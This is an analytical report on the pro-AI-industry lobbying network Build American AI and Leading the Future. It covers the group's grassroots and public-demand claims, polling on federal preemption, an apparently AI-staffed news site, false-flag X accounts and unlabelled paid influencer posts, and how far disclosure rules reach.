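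*Trend Alert* (2021) examines the closest comparison, an organisation that recruited volunteers to push political topics up Twitter's list of trends during an Indian general election. The study calls this "astroturfing with genuine support" because the organisers planned the action but the volunteers believed in the cause. It concludes that whether this counts as authentic participation depends on who is judging. Build American AI's list also combines central planning with real people, but the evidence that they believe in the cause is weaker, because many of them may only have typed in an email address, whereas the Indian volunteers posted messages.

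The list is therefore not astroturf in the strict sense of fake citizens. It comes closer under the test that Alloing and colleagues propose, which is whether a campaign hides its author and exaggerates its popular origins. The campaign only partly hid its author, but it clearly exaggerated its popular origins, more by calling its supporters "grassroots advocates" than by how it recruited them.

Opponents also call their campaigns grassroots. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. During the 2025 fight over the ten-year moratorium, ARI used the phrase "grassroots effort" for a drive that collected more than 25,000 petitions in two weeks. ARI's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI Commission to oppose preemption* uses the phrase again for a drive with more than 25,000 petitions, over 3,000 of them from the districts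 of the commission's three co-chairs. These totals are far smaller than Build American AI's, but the request was much clearer, because anyone who signed was opposing the preemption of state AI laws.

Other opponents are less accurate. QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, collects names through *No AI money in politics*, an Action Network form that puts Leading the Future at $200 million. CNBC reported that Leading the Future itself claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. QuitGPT's own site, *Bleeding the Future*, tells visitors that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, but neither OpenAI nor Palantir appears among its reported donors. People who sign up there also get a slanted account of what they are joining.

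### "Broad public demand"

When the campaign launched, three months before the group announced its 500,000 names, Nathan Leamer claimed "broad public demand" for action by Congress and for "a uniform national approach to AI". Polls are a better guide to public demand than the list, because the people on the list are self-selected and even a million names would be well under 1 per cent of American adults. The polls support the claim about action by Congress much more than the claim about a uniform national approach.

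Voters do want politicians to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, published by the Rainey Center, a think tank, Harbath reported that 81 per cent of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combined regulation with job protection, so someone who cared only about jobs could have said yes. It also didn't specify the kind of plan, which could be strict or lenient and might leave state laws alone.

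Voters seem less enthusiastic about AI than Build American AI's ads would suggest. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked voters whether they agreed with various public statements about the technology. The most popular positive statement was by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the benefits of faster scientific progress. Some 38 per cent agreed with it, 18 per cent disagreed and 44 per cent did neither. Calls for careful stewardship of AI were more popular than expansive praise.

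The Institute for Family Studies has strong views on technology and family life, and might have written survey questions that favoured its own side. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026), anticipates this concern, noting that respondents, if anything, suspected the survey of leaning towards AI companies. It also reports dozens of hostile written comments and very few positive ones. But the institute didn't formally code those comments, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to write them.

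Leamer has better support for what he told Axios in February, that leading the world in AI appeals to Americans "as people learn more" about its benefits. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* fits the claim that leadership appeals to Americans. It also found that people more familiar with AI were more likely to see American leadership as vital, even after controlling for sex, education and age. That doesn't show that learning about AI changed anyone's mind, since people who were already enthusiastic may have learned more about it. Familiarity made no difference to how much people worried about China leading the world in AI, which is awkward for a campaign built around "beat China". People can also want American companies to lead and still want them regulated.

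Wording matters most for questions about preemption. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, said voters believe by two to one that states should be able to pass their own AI laws, but it named no poll. Even if the figure is right, many of the same voters might also say yes to "one national standard", because the two answers conflict only if the federal law overrides the state ones. A fair question would state that choice and describe the proposed federal rules. None of the findings above measures support for overriding state laws with those rules, so they can't show broad demand for what Build American AI wants.

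By October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard had become politically untenable. They wrote that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation", which is consistent with the surveys, though they cited no poll for it.

### Was the campaign a message test?

Another possibility is that the group ran the campaign to build a brand and find out which arguments for AI work on the public, and that the names themselves mattered less. Critics have hinted at this more than they have argued it. QuitGPT calls Leading the Future "a laboratory for high-tech propaganda", but its evidence is a set of allegations about a false Twitter account, a news site with AI reporters and payments to influencers. Those are ways of spreading messages, and they don't show that anyone measured which messages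 worked.

The closest thing to evidence that Build American AI compared scripts is WIRED's reporting, excerpted in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). The group gave online creators sample lines about China, personal data and jobs. It also briefed them on reaching beyond left-leaning women's lifestyle and family content to political commentators, business and technology figures, and men's lifestyle influencers. The reporting shows that the group scripted messages and targeted audiences carefully, but not that it compared one script with another.

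No document has come to light that shows Build American AI testing its messages, but one from the other side of the debate suggests what such a document might contain. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups, held in July and August, that recorded reactions to warnings about AI. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women separately. It found that the case for safety guardrails worked with all four groups when it began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moved on to emerging and future dangers.

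Build American AI probably still did some testing. It ran several slogans that led to sign-up forms, and any competent advertiser would check which one brought in the most sign-ups per dollar. Such routine testing wouldn't make the supporters any less real. The branding half of the theory is stronger, because Stand With Crypto had already shown how useful a large number of supporters can be in Washington, whether or not they do anything.

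## Messages that went out under other names

Build American AI built its list of supporters with ads that anyone could trace to it. In 2026 reporters connected the group and Leading the Future to messages that didn't identify either of them: articles on a news site apparently staffed by AI, posts from two anonymous X accounts, and paid posts by social media influencers. The evidence is strongest for the X accounts, because Build American AI admitted one of its vendors was behind them. Leading the Future said a vendor seemed to have used the news site, but nobody has shown who paid for the articles. The influencer story depends largely on one journalist's account of an offer she received.

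### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026 a "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, to ask for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Chen would only do the interview in writing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI industry, concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was almost certainly software and that Acutus had no human reporters.

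Acutus launched on 29 December 2025 and published 94 articles in under four months. It had no bylines or named editors, but described its work as "independent reporting". Johnston ran every article through Pangram, an AI text detector, which classed 69 per cent as fully AI-generated and another 28 per cent as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, so these percentages are weak evidence on their own.

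The site's code is better evidence, because its operators left parts of their editing tool in a file that every visitor's browser downloads. These included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. Timestamps in the site's public data suggest that people did very little checking. An automated reviewer flagged problems in each draft, and the operators typically dealt with all of them within 44 seconds and published 10 seconds later. For 42 of the articles, the reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision".

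The interviews seem to have fooled at least one real person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, who wrote on LinkedIn that he had shared his thoughts with "a production of a number of independent journalists".

The case that Acutus was automated is strong, but the case that Leading the Future was behind it was much weaker when Johnston published, because it relied on several business relationships. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and two of them came from Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, who had written one and reposted the other. Tom's Hardware also noted this pattern. Acutus had quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles often suited Novus's clients, which included Targeted Victory, the firm founded by Leading the Future's Zac Moffatt. The site's AI coverage also resembled the super PAC's arguments. It criticised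 Anthropic and states that regulate AI, and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI.

None of this is a record of payment. Johnston introduced his conclusion with "If I'm right", and Futurism's news story about his findings, *Pressing Matter*, acknowledged that they were "not a smoking gun". Some of his findings also suggest that the site was not built for the AI lobby. Only about 15 per cent of the articles, or roughly 14, dealt with AI. Others favoured drug makers, cryptocurrency firms, cinema owners and Republican Senate candidates. That looks more like the work of a public relations firm with several clients, including the AI industry.

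Leading the Future's reply strengthened the evidence for part of the link. In a statement quoted by Obsolete, the super PAC said that it hadn't known of Acutus before the article appeared, that a third-party vendor seemed to have used the platform "without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. It didn't name the vendor or explain what it meant by "used", which could be anything from pitching a story to commissioning an attack on a critic.

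Obsolete went further than the evidence when it wrote that Johnston had caught Build American AI "paying a contractor" that used AI journalists to smear critics. Johnston's article documents no payment, and the statement about a vendor came from the super PAC, not its nonprofit.

Acutus probably had few human readers. But its operators let other publishers reprint its articles for free, and the operators also set up files to help AI systems read them. The articles could therefore have influenced what chatbots tell people, though there is no evidence that they did.

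The possible harm to individuals is easier to see. One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, for suggesting on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. It named the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which had nothing to do with the podcast, and reported that Acutus had asked each of them whether they would keep working with him. In August, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) noted that Acutus had published nothing new since Johnston's story.

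### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

In June 2026 Johnston and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" attacked people who warn about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as someone with an extreme version of their views.

Obsolete reprints their description of John Doomer's posts. The account responded to a warning about AI by showing an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". It also claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the cooling systems in their data centers. The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman. People associated with Leading the Future blamed this sort of language from AI's critics for attacks on Altman.

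The Midas Project called part of the evidence in its report circumstantial. Some of the case concerned who shared the posts. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* said that almost everyone who amplified them was affiliated with Leading the Future, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto. It also named Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive. This is suggestive, but people often share posts without knowing who wrote them.

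Transformer reported that, within days of OpenAI's 1 June statement distancing itself from Leading the Future, Build American AI admitted that an "outside vendor" of its own was behind multiple anonymous accounts that Johnston and Lorenz had exposed. The group said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy, which suggests that they were some part of it.

Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, objected that Transformer's editor and staff had taken money from, or worked for, organisations such as Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Transformer printed his statement in *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. His objection is a fair reason to read Transformer's analysis with care, but it has little bearing on an admission by Leamer's own organisation.

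The admission does not establish who wrote the posts, who approved them or whether anyone at Build American AI read them beforehand. The Tech Oversight Project therefore claims too much in its headline. "False-flag" is a reasonable description of an account that pretended to belong to the other side. But the vendor worked for Build American AI, and nobody has shown that Leading the Future paid for those posts. The rifle post was menacing, but it is debatable whether it was a call for violence.

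The two accounts also deserve different judgements. "Doomers are dumb" hid its author but expressed a hostility to AI's critics that the author's client plausibly shared. Anonymous argument has a long history in American politics, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. John Doomer gave readers false evidence about what AI's critics believe. The dryer lint is hard to take seriously, so the account could be defended as satire, but only if readers could tell it was a joke. Anyone who took it at face value would have concluded that people who worry about AI are dangerous.

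Obsolete also mentions that Johnston found pornographic bot accounts boosting posts from organisations that Leading the Future backs. This is much weaker evidence of deception by the network, because anyone can use bots to boost someone else's posts.

### The paid influencers

Lorenz had a more direct source for her May 2026 WIRED story about influencers because, according to Obsolete, Build American AI's campaign had offered her money to promote a message about "the purported dangers of Chinese AI". In *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the same month, the campaign group Tech Oversight Project accused the network of "laundering its pro-industry talking points through undisclosed influencer ads" on TikTok and Instagram.

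A journalist's first-hand account of an offer is good evidence that somebody was recruiting influencers, but not of how many posts went out or how many lacked a label. Obsolete and the Tech Oversight Project are both hostile to Leading the Future and both relied on Lorenz, so they aren't independent confirmation. Obsolete's article includes no reply from Build American AI about the influencers.

OpenAI has distanced itself from the network's methods in general. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told the news service WP Intelligence that the company wasn't "so much into the tactics", according to Transformer. In its June statement, OpenAI said that groups campaigning on AI should not use "tactics like astroturfing".

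### What the labelling rules cover

The reporting does not show that the influencer posts broke federal law, because no one set of rules fully covers paid political messages on social media.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and its Endorsement Guides require influencers to clearly disclose a payment, a free product or any other connection to a seller that the audience wouldn't expect. The guides concern the marketing of products, but they define "product" broadly enough to include a whole industry, so they might cover a paid post urging people to choose an American chatbot over a Chinese one. But a post arguing that China's progress in AI threatens Americans is political speech, which the FTC doesn't regulate and the First Amendment strongly protects. The FTC also has limited power over genuine nonprofits.

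The FEC's labelling rules, like its reporting rules, mostly concern elections. A super PAC must put a "paid for by" notice on its public advertising. Other groups need one mainly when they urge a vote for or against a federal candidate, ask for political contributions, or name a candidate on television or radio within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. A paid message about China or a national AI standard does none of these things.

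Broadcast law is stricter, requiring television and radio stations to tell their audience who paid for an ad, whether it promotes a product or a policy. If Build American AI bought time on a local station for a script about China, the station would have to name the sponsor, but if it paid someone on TikTok to read the same script, no federal rule would clearly require that person to mention the money. TikTok has long prohibited creators from accepting payment for political content, but it can enforce that rule only if it finds out about the payment.

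These rules apply even less to Acutus and the X accounts. A news site doesn't have to reveal who funds it, and someone who posts an opinion on X doesn't have to give a real name.

### Hiding the speaker and hiding the donors

These practices and Build American AI's undisclosed donors are separate problems, because they differ in what the audience could find out. Critics often call both dark money.

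| Message | Apparent speaker | What the audience could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big election ad | Think Big | the sponsor and, through filings, its donors |
| Build American AI issue ad | Build American AI | the sponsor, but few of its donors |
| Influencer post without a label | the influencer | neither, from the post |
| Acutus article | an independent journalist | neither, from the article |
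| John Doomer post | an extreme critic of AI | neither, from the post |

Readers of an unlabelled post don't know that an organisation wants to persuade them, so they can't discount the message for that reason, as they could with an ad from Build American AI.

The two problems also have different remedies. John Doomer's readers would have been just as misled if Build American AI had published every donor's name. An influencer could make a paid post honest by adding "paid for by Build American AI", without the group naming its donors.

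A campaign that signs its ads can still send contradictory messages. Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in the midterms, describes a Think Big ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another AI super PAC ad promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai could find the Think Big ad under its sponsor's name in Google's public records, though the contradiction may look cynical. Names can mislead too, and Techdirt's *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) argues that political committees get some of their influence from theirs. A committee with a misleading name still has to file reports, whereas John Doomer filed nothing.

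### Who answers for a vendor

Leading the Future blamed a vendor for Acutus, and Build American AI blamed one for the X accounts. Both explanations may be true. Political groups hire consultants, who hire other firms, and a client may never see most of the resulting posts.

This would be a poor excuse in commercial advertising. The FTC tells companies that they remain responsible for promotion they hand to an outside firm, and expects them to train and monitor the people who promote their products. Issue campaigns have no equivalent duty, but the same reasoning applies because the client chooses the vendor, sets the brief and benefits if the message works.

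By its own account, Leading the Future did at least dismiss the vendor that had used Acutus. That makes the X accounts harder to excuse, because John Doomer seems to have been posting before the Acutus story broke in April. A check of the network's other contractors that spring could well have found the account before two reporters did in June.

Outsiders can't easily test either explanation, because the network's public filings show little about who did the work. The two organisations could clear up much of the doubt by naming the vendors and publishing the instructions they were given.
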